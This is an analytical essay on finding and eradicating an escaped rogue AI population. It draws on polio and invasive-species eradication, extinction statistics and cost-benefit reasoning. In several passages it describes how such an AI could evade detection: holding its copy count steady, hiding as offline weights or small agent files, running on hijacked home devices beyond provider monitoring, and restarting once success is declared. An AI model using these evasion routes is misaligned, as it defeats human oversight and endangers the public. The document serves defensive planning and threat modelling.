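According to Akst's *Polio Reemerges in Nigeria*, a WHO spokeswoman called Nigeria's case the first time a country had stopped transmission and then found its own virus again. But the virus's genes suggested that transmission had never stopped. Its closest known relative dated from 2013, according to *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017), or from 2011, according to the WHO's version of the report (Jorba, wa Nganda and colleagues). The virus had therefore spread unseen for about three years, and perhaps five, so even the three-year rule might not have been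 long enough.

Famulare's model assumed that surveillance would find cases wherever infected people were. But in Borno, an insurgency had put about half of all settlements out of reach, and no polio work took place in the areas that insurgents held. Health workers found the four cases in accessible areas, two of them in children whose families had fled inaccessible ones. Officials check that surveillance is working by counting cases of sudden paralysis from other causes. Nearly all districts in Nigeria were reporting more than enough of these, so the check didn't reveal the gap in Borno.

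Nightingale and colleagues later estimated that Nigeria's surveillance had only a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was present at the low level they chose. They calculated an 85% probability that the country was free of it after 23 months without a detection. The simple formula, with p at 0.5 and d at 0.07, gives 84%. By August 2020, when officials certified that wild polio was gone, the team's method gave 98%.

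The answer also depended on how much infection the method was meant to rule out. The main calculation used a level of one infection per 100,000 children in a district. With a level of one per 10,000, the method gave high confidence by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading. Officials hunting a rogue AI would likewise have to say how many surviving copies a period without detections was supposed to rule out, and if one copy could rebuild the population, they would have to rule out even a single survivor.

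*Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson, 2018) defends the three-year rule for places with good surveillance, and notes that surveillance probably had gaps in every documented case of long silent spread. The rule is reasonable for polio, but a search for a rogue AI would probably have large gaps, such as old devices in people's homes.

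Famulare also found that the hardest population to rule out is one that neither grows nor shrinks on average, because a shrinking population soon dies out and a growing one soon produces a case that somebody notices. A rogue AI could deliberately keep its population near this steady level by making new copies only to replace those it lost.

### Judging from past sightings

Sometimes nobody knows d. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a way to infer extinction from the dates on which people had seen a species. The longer the time since the last sighting, compared with the usual gap between sightings, the stronger the evidence of extinction. A few years without a sighting mean little for a species that people saw only once a decade.

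Suppose investigators confirm ten sightings of a rogue AI over 12 months, the last at the end of month 12, and then none for six months. If the AI were still active and sightings were equally likely throughout the 18 months, each would have a 12/18 chance of falling in the first 12. The probability that all ten would is (12/18)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

That is the chance of such a silence if the AI has survived, which is different from the chance that the AI has survived given the silence. Kalkowska and colleagues criticise an earlier polio study for a similar mismatch. The study estimated how often three years would pass between cases while the virus was spreading, but officials need to know how likely the virus is to be still spreading after three years without a case.

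Solow also gave a Bayesian version. With k sightings, the last at time t in a record of length T, the odds of survival are multiplied by

(k − 1) / [(T/t)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1]

This calculation assumes that the sighting rate was constant and that extinction, if it happened, was equally likely at any time in the record. With ten sightings, six months of silence multiplies the odds of survival by 0.24, which lowers a 50% chance of survival to 19%. With only three sightings, the factor is 1.6, so the same silence would be no evidence of extinction.

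A purge would break the assumption of a constant sighting rate, because there would be fewer copies to see and the survivors might be more careful. Some statistical models allow sightings to become rarer over time, but they can't account for a target that decides to hide. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody saw between 1997 and 2014, despite thorough searches in 2005 and 2006.

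False sightings cause the opposite problem. Two plausible ways of treating doubtful sightings of the ivory-billed woodpecker led to different conclusions about whether the bird was extinct. Investigators of a rogue AI would have similar trouble with a computer break-in, because either a surviving copy or a criminal using the same public model might be responsible.

### When to stop looking

Searchers can never be completely sure that the last copy is gone, so they need some other reason to stop. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call certainty that an invasive species is gone "fanciful", because surveys miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. They object to declaring success when the chance that the species remains falls to an arbitrary level, such as 5% or 1%. Instead, they would stop after the number of surveys without a sighting that minimises the expected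 total cost of further searching and of the damage from stopping too soon. When they applied this rule to a campaign against the weed *Helenium amarum*, they found that the managers had been cautious about when to stop.

As a simplification, another month of searching is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of survivors (p) times d times the loss that finding them would prevent. In the table, a month of searching costs $10 million and p starts at 0.5. All the figures are invented.

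| Monthly chance of detection | Loss if survivors go unfound | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | After 14 quiet months |
| 20% | $100 billion | After 35 quiet months |
| 1% | $1 billion | Immediately |
| 1% | $100 billion | After 38 quiet years |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that copies survive, a month of searching has a 1% chance of detecting them if they do, and the loss at stake is $1 billion. The rule ends the search at once, because another month would prevent an expected loss of only $5 million. Ending the search should be a separate decision from declaring success, so officials in that position should look for a better method or strengthen their defences, and they should certainly not announce that the AI is gone.

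Regan and colleagues' rule requires an estimate of d. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* avoids the need for one by combining a similar cost calculation with Solow's method.

### What running and stored copies leave behind

A running copy uses a processor and electricity, and it usually has to communicate. If it rents computers, it also has to pay for them. Copying its weights to other machines creates traffic that may look unusual.

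In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of evidence that an AI might be operating outside human control. They think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the companies that run leading models for customers. An agent that depends on such a model has to send every step of its reasoning through one of a few providers. Odd bills and purchases of computing power could also be clues. Copying between cloud servers is hard to see from outside, but would be much easier to detect if regulators had access to companies' records. None of these methods has been tested on a real escape, because nobody has confirmed one of the kind they were designed to catch.

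They also work less well as an AI moves from rented servers to hardware it controls. A copy running its own weights on hijacked TV boxes doesn't need to contact a model provider or pay a cloud company. Zhou and Freeman warn that such a population would have no central point to shut off. It would also have no central point to monitor. The best detection methods would therefore be weakest against the copies most likely to survive a purge.

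A stored copy on an unplugged disk uses no computing power, sends no traffic and makes no payments. For anyone monitoring for these signs, d is zero, so (1 − d)ⁿ is always 1 and finding nothing leaves the probability of survivors at p. Searchers could scan the files on computers they were allowed to inspect, but they would miss offline disks and might not recognise encrypted weights.

Some stored copies could be tiny. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents, such as those built with the open-source software OpenClaw, that consist of a few text files and use an outside model to think. Those files could sit unnoticed in an old email account. To run again, the agent would need access to a model, and if it used a commercial provider, the provider could see its requests.

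### A goal that officials can test

Officials can't show that no stored copy exists, and for an open-weight model they already know that many do. They can more realistically test whether a restarted copy would be found and removed before it spread. A red team (people paid to act as attackers) could start harmless test copies on different kinds of devices without warning the defenders. The defenders' success rate on each kind of device would show where copies might spread faster than defenders could remove them. The tests would have to include neglected home devices and networks abroad, or they would repeat the mistake made in Borno.

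A quiet period is also better evidence about restarts than about stored copies. Suppose defenders would notice 80% of restarts and have noticed none in five years. If restarts happened at random at an average of 0.75 a year, the chance of noticing none would be about 5%. Officials could then be fairly confident that the true rate was lower, but they couldn't rule out one restart every two years. The 80% figure would have to come from tests, and a clever AI might hide better than the red team did.

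Suppressing restarts would still be containment, but officials could publish a target, measure their performance against it and notice when it got worse.

### The damage from declaring success too soon

A false declaration of eradication is dangerous mainly because people act on it. Governments might dismiss the searchers and reconnect networks, which would make surviving copies harder to detect and let them spread faster. If the monthly chance of detection fell from 20% to 1%, another quiet year would be only weak evidence that no copies remained, but the public would probably take it as confirmation. An AI that had left a small program to watch the news, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, could use the declaration as its signal to restart.

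Kalkowska and colleagues describe the same danger for polio. Keeping the oral vaccine longer than necessary has drawbacks, but withdrawing it too early could let wild virus return and cause an outbreak that would be very hard to control. Nigeria had come off the endemic list in 2015, but it had not completed certification, and its surveillance and vaccination teams were still working. Within a week of the announcement in August 2016, they had vaccinated about 816,000 children in five districts of Borno. They then extended the campaign to more than 30 million children across northern Nigeria.

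*A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* put the chance that the virus was gone from Kano, another northern state, at 91% in October 2015. It said that this did not justify any immediate cut in vaccination. Officials who were 91% sure that a rogue AI was gone could likewise keep the searchers and the cheaper monitoring in place, and lift the most harmful restrictions, such as internet shutdowns, first.

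## How should the dangers of eradication be weighed against those of tolerating survivors?

Governments should try to eradicate a rogue AI population only if the attempt would leave people with a smaller total chance of catastrophe than living with the survivors, and if the reduction justifies what people would give up to achieve it. Nobody can measure these chances today, but people can use a simple formula to see which of them matter most and, when they disagree about a campaign, which estimates they disagree on.

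### Adding up the risks

Let H be the probability that a rogue AI causes a catastrophe, such as hundreds of millions of deaths, within a given period if governments merely contain it. A campaign brings in three more numbers:

- k is the chance that the campaign itself causes a catastrophe, perhaps through a long blackout or a nuclear war.
- s is the chance that it removes every copy.
- H′ is the probability that survivors cause a catastrophe after a failed campaign. It may be higher than H if the survivors have learned to hide.

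With a campaign, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. The campaign may cause it, with probability k. Or the campaign may do no such damage (1 − k) but fail (1 − s), and the survivors may then cause it (H′). The total risk is therefore

k + (1 − k)(1 − s)H′

The campaign makes people safer if this total is less than H. If H′ equals H and the risks are small, this means s must be greater than roughly k/H. For example, if the campaign has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (k) and the survivors have a 5% chance of causing one (H), the campaign needs about a one-in-five chance of success. If k is greater than H, the campaign makes people less safe even if it is certain to succeed.

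### A ten-year example

Suppose k is 2%, s is 50% and the period is ten years. All numbers in this example are invented. The answer depends mostly on the hazard, the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. It starts at 0.1% in every row of the table.

| Assumption | Risk with containment | Risk with a campaign | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard stays at 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 2.5% | Containment |
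| Hazard doubles every two years | 8.6% | 6.2% | Campaign |
| Hazard doubles every two years, and a failed campaign doubles it again from the start | 8.6% | 10.0% | Containment |
| Hazard doubles every two years, and a new rogue population appears three years after a success | 8.6% | 10.1% | Containment |

In the first row, the campaign is more dangerous than the AI. In the second, the hazard reaches 3.2% a year by the end of the decade, and the campaign is safer if s is above about 22%. In the third, where failure makes the survivors twice as dangerous, the campaign is safer only if s is above about 59%.

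The last row assumes that the new population is as dangerous as the old one would have been by then. The campaign then achieves little, because more than half of the ten-year risk falls in the last two years and three quiet years at the beginning remove only a small part of it. This is a serious problem for a campaign against an open-weight model.

Over a decade, eradication is therefore justified only if the hazard grows fairly fast. With k at 2% and s at 50%, and if a failed campaign does no extra harm, the hazard has to double about every three years for the campaign to break even. That might happen if survivors kept switching to better public models. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year could also justify a campaign, but it would take about 40 years to break even, and only if no new rogue population appeared in that time.

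Officials can also use the formula to decide how drastic a campaign should be. Harsher measures usually raise both s and k. With the values in the second row of the table, a measure that adds ten percentage points to the chance of success is worth taking only if it adds less than about 0.9 points to k. Cancelling stolen passwords would easily pass this test, but exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth would almost certainly fail it.

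Money and disruption matter only if the campaign lowers the total risk, because a low cost can't justify one that raises it. In the second row, the campaign lowers the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. If people valued avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of the world's economic output, that reduction would be worth about $24 trillion. A shutdown that cost a fifth of one year's output would cancel nearly all of that benefit.

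### Paying for the last cases

Economists have worked out when eradicating a disease saves money. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, like Bomford and O'Brien's work, compares the cost of a campaign with the permanent saving it would bring. If governments spent $1 billion a year on containing a threat, the present value of that spending at 5% interest would be $20 billion, so they would gain from any campaign that cost less than that and was certain to work. A campaign with a 50% chance of success would be worth at most $10 billion.

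The last cases are usually the most expensive to eliminate, as with the last goat on Raoul Island, and *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment* warns that a long, costly endgame can tire out funders. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* projected that the cost per treatment in a programme to eradicate river blindness in Africa would rise from $1.50 in 2030 to $3.90 near the end. Even so, it estimated that eradication would cost $2.7 billion in total by 2045, versus $4.3 billion for control, because treatment could eventually stop.

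For a disease that can be eradicated, the best policy in the model from *Optimal disease eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) is either eradication or a low vaccination rate, never a high rate that falls short of eradication. Intuitively, a country that vaccinates almost enough people to eradicate the disease pays nearly the full price every year and can never stop. By the same reasoning, governments shouldn't pay for near-total suppression of a rogue AI indefinitely if they could eradicate it.

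Eradicating a rogue AI population would probably save less money than eradicating smallpox did. Defenders would still have to look for new escapes, patch devices and guard weights, so much of the cost of containment would continue. Even for diseases, *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) warns that people who stop paying for control measures have to accept a possibly great risk that the disease will return.

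Barrett also shows that a campaign can fail even when it would benefit the world greatly. A disease survives if a single country fails to eliminate it, and the last country to act considers only its own benefit. That benefit shrinks as its neighbours clear the disease, since fewer infections cross its borders. Barrett estimates that smallpox eradication returned about $90 for every dollar spent. Yet the WHO approved the campaign's initial budget by only two votes, and donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash for the first seven years. A country with a few quiet rogue copies might likewise see little reason to search every home for them.

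### The argument over polio

Health officials have already faced this choice with polio. *Is polio eradication realistic?* (Arita, Nakane and Fenner, 2006) called for a shift from eradication to control. Its argument carried weight because Arita had run the WHO's smallpox eradication unit and Fenner had chaired the commission that certified the eradication of smallpox.

Arita and colleagues cited polio's symptomless infections and vaccine-derived outbreaks. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, *Is Polio Eradication Realistic?*, they also argued that an eradication programme should last no more than about 10 to 15 years, because enthusiasm fades. Foreign aid hid part of the cost, since poor countries had to divert their own health workers to use it. They proposed keeping up emergency measures until there were fewer than 500 cases a year in fewer than ten countries. After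 that, ordinary vaccination programmes would handle polio.

The risk analysts Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied with a model in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007). They estimated that relying on routine vaccination alone would cost more than $3.5 billion over 20 years and could leave about 200,000 children paralysed every year in low-income countries. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year could cost around $10 billion. Eradication would cost less and result in fewer cases than either, even if finishing it took several billion dollars more. Bruce Aylward, who ran the WHO's polio programme, said in *Polio eradication cheaper than control* (2007) that "effective control" was a false premise for a disease like polio.

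However, the model's conclusion holds only as long as eradication is "technically achievable", and Arita and colleagues doubted that it was, so the two sides were partly disagreeing about s, the chance of success. Spending an extra $5 billion to finish eradication, which would save $10 billion if it succeeded, is a good investment at an 80% chance of success and a bad one at 20%.

Events since then have given each side some support. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) reports a combined 951 cases over that period in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries where wild polio is endemic. That is about 86 a year, far below the 1,500 a year in the model's stricter control policy. Aiming for zero has in effect produced very tight control of the wild virus, but it has needed about $1 billion a year from outside donors.

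Delays have also made the investment look worse. Economists had estimated net benefits of $48–59 billion in 2019 dollars if the programme succeeded by 2012. *An Updated Economic Analysis of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* lowered this to $28 billion, assuming success in 2023, which didn't happen. Both estimates compare the programme with never having started it, so they can't show whether continuing is worthwhile now. To judge that, donors need estimates of the remaining costs and the current chance of success.

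Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens also found that wavering commitment led to failure, higher total costs and many more cases. Britain's decision to end its direct funding of the global polio programme may soon test this finding. Doctors quoted by Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, warn that the decision could weaken efforts against polio worldwide. In the model, s depends partly on whether people will still be funding the campaign in its tenth year.

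A government could at least be open about how much it is spending to improve the chance of eradication. *Economic evaluation of disease elimination* (Antillon, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes calculating the extra cost of choosing a strategy that is more likely to eliminate a disease over the one that gives the best value for money, and applies the method to sleeping sickness. Officials hunting a rogue AI could do the same calculation for raising the chance of success (s) from, say, 50% to 60%.

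### When the loss might have no limit

Some people would reject this arithmetic because the loss from a rogue AI could be almost unlimited. The best-known version of their argument comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that rare disasters can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a result now known as the dismal theorem.

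The answer depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. Under one common assumption, each halving of income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, so n halvings make it 4ⁿ times as valuable. Economists calculate the dollar's expected value by multiplying its value in each possible future by that future's probability and adding the results.

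Suppose the chance of n halvings is 1% divided by n². Ten halvings then have a 0.01% chance, but an extra dollar would be worth about a million times as much, so that future adds about 105 to the total. Twenty halvings are a quarter as likely but add about 27 million, and the total grows without limit as more halvings are included. Such a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. With a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, the probabilities eventually shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

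Weitzman argued that probability distributions tend to have fat tails when people know little about how a system behaves outside their experience. He used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and an allowance for gases released by warming itself, to estimate a chance of about 5% that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and about 1% that it would exceed 20°C. He called these estimates unbelievably crude, but said this was unavoidable for events far outside experience. Estimates of the danger from a rogue AI are unavoidably crude for the same reason.

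Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the policy advice then depends heavily on that value. Weitzman also admitted that applying the theorem was "exceedingly tricky", and by 2011 was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman, 2011).

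The theorem also fails to settle the choice because the campaign could itself cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as an infinite loss, then any k above zero gives the campaign an infinite expected loss, just as any H above zero does for containment. We can then choose between them only by comparing how likely each is to lead to catastrophe. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to study unlikely disasters carefully, but the ones a campaign might cause need as much study as the ones the AI might cause.

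A rogue AI is also only one of several dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that averting every catastrophe can be a mistake even if averting each one alone is worth the cost. In their example, two disasters are certain to happen unless averted, and each would halve people's future consumption. People could avert either one by permanently giving up 35% of their consumption. They would be willing to give up as much as 40% to avert one with the other still coming, so averting each looks worthwhile.

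But giving up 35% twice leaves people with only about 42% of their consumption. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, where a number closer to zero is better, averting neither disaster scores −5, averting both −4.73, and averting just one −4.62. Averting just one is best because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

This matters only for very large projects. A worldwide shutdown lasting months might stop a country from preparing for pandemics, and would leave hospitals less able to cope with one that arrived during it, but a team cancelling passwords wouldn't stop those preparations. Other dangers can also make removing a rogue AI more valuable. In the same example, people would give up only 33% of their consumption to avert a disaster if it were the only one they faced.

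### Precaution, regret and tiny probabilities

The strongest version of the precautionary principle cannot settle the choice between eradication and tolerating survivors, although precaution seems to favour eradication because it tells people to act against a possible catastrophe without waiting for proof. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule something out, it also rules out any remedy that might cause one. A surviving AI might destroy civilisation, and so might an eradication campaign that accidentally started a nuclear war, so the principle forbids both options even though people have to choose one.

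Manson's objection is convincing against that version, but a weaker one survives it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. This supports measures such as patching software and guarding model weights, which can't cause a catastrophe themselves. It doesn't favour a drastic campaign over containment, because either could end in disaster.

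Another rule, minimax regret, does give an answer. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951 for choices where nobody knows the probabilities. People work out the most that each option could fall short of the best alternative, then choose the option with the smallest such shortfall. The campaign is 1.5 percentage points worse than containment in the first row of the earlier table, and containment is 2.4 points worse than the campaign in the second. Under this rule, the campaign is therefore the better choice.

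Raising k from 2% to 4% would change that recommendation to containment, because the campaign's largest shortfall would then be 3.5 points and containment's only 0.5. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each row is, so someone who was 99% sure that the hazard would stay constant would get the same advice as someone who was sure it would double every two years. Whoever writes the list of scenarios has a lot of influence over the result.

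Supporters of eradication might instead appeal to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If 10²⁰ people could live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives. On that reasoning, a single copy on a lost disk could justify years of blackouts. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes outweigh any ordinary good.

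*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows that it is difficult to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. A theory that isn't fanatical must either sometimes require giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow option A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. So it would be too quick to say that people should ignore tiny probabilities.

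But nobody can estimate a one-in-a-trillion chance well enough to act on it here. Years of blackouts might also lead to extinction, and the chance of that is probably much larger than one in a trillion. The case for a campaign is far stronger if H is several per cent, as in the second row of the table, because then it doesn't depend on fanaticism.

### Waiting to learn more

Officials who don't know whether the hazard is growing might prefer to wait and find out. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting with the example of a wild area that someone wants to develop. People who preserve the area can still build if they later learn that development would have been better, but they can't restore the wilderness if they build and regret it. An irreversible choice therefore has to be enough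 better than the reversible one to make up for the options it removes.

Suppose officials think the hazard is equally likely to stay at 0.1% a year or to double every two years, and that a failed campaign does no extra harm. The average risk over ten years is about 4.3% if they launch the campaign now, about 4.8% if they never launch it, and about 3.7% if they wait two years, learn whether the hazard is growing, and launch only if it is. Waiting is best because it often avoids a dangerous campaign against survivors who weren't getting more dangerous.

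This calculation assumes the campaign would be just as likely to work in two years. If its chance of success fell from 50% to less than about 33%, launching it now would be better. A rogue population that doubled every week would grow from 100 copies to more than 25,000 in two months. Someone might also publish the weights during the delay, and nobody could reverse that. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore applies to waiting as well as to attacking, since letting an AI spread can be just as irreversible.

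Waiting makes sense, then, only while containment keeps the population from growing and officials are learning from the delay. They would learn little from two years without a catastrophe, which is almost as likely if the hazard is growing (99.7%) as if it is constant (99.8%). They would learn more by examining captured copies for new abilities and testing whether defenders still remove planted copies as quickly as before.

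Officials can cancel passwords, patch devices and prepare backup power while they investigate, since none of these rules out a larger campaign later. A long blackout does permanent damage, so ordering one requires much better evidence than these steps do.

### Striking early, then suppressing

Governments can also combine the two approaches by striking while there are few copies and suppressing whatever survives. An early strike could be small, perhaps involving a few data centres and one round of software updates, so it would be less likely than an all-out campaign to cause a catastrophe. It might also be less likely to destroy every copy.

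Suppose an early strike has a k of only 0.2% and a 30% chance of removing every copy. Suppose also that strong suppression, with constant patching and removal, would halve the hazard of ordinary containment. These numbers are also invented. The table uses the same two hazards as before.

| Policy | Ten-year risk if the hazard is steady | Ten-year risk if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
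| Ordinary containment | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| All-out campaign, then ordinary containment if it fails | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Early strike, then ordinary containment if it fails | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Strong suppression alone | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Early strike, then strong suppression if it fails | 0.5% | 3.3% |

When the hazard from survivors is growing, the early strike does as well as the all-out campaign. It is less likely to succeed, but its much lower danger makes up for that. Combining the early strike with strong suppression gives the lowest risk when the hazard is growing, and almost the same risk as suppression alone when the hazard is steady. Officials could therefore choose the combination without first settling whether survivors would become more dangerous.

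The table is biased towards suppression, which is assumed to be harmless and equally effective for ten years. Permanent internet restrictions would have their own k. A defence that halved the hazard at first might stop working as the survivors learned, and voters might get tired of paying for it. The early strike could also backfire by warning the copies it missed.

Under this policy, governments would have to pay for strong suppression indefinitely, but suppressing the survivors might add fairly little to their costs, because even after eradication they would need most of the same defences against the next escape. Barrett and Hoel's result seems to count against the policy because of this continuing expense, and it would be a powerful objection if eradication let governments stop paying.

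If the hazard is growing anyway, officials can still escalate. They should agree in advance on what would trigger this, such as capturing copies with dangerous new abilities or a sharp fall in the share of test copies that defenders find. Otherwise they might delay until the campaign had little chance of working.
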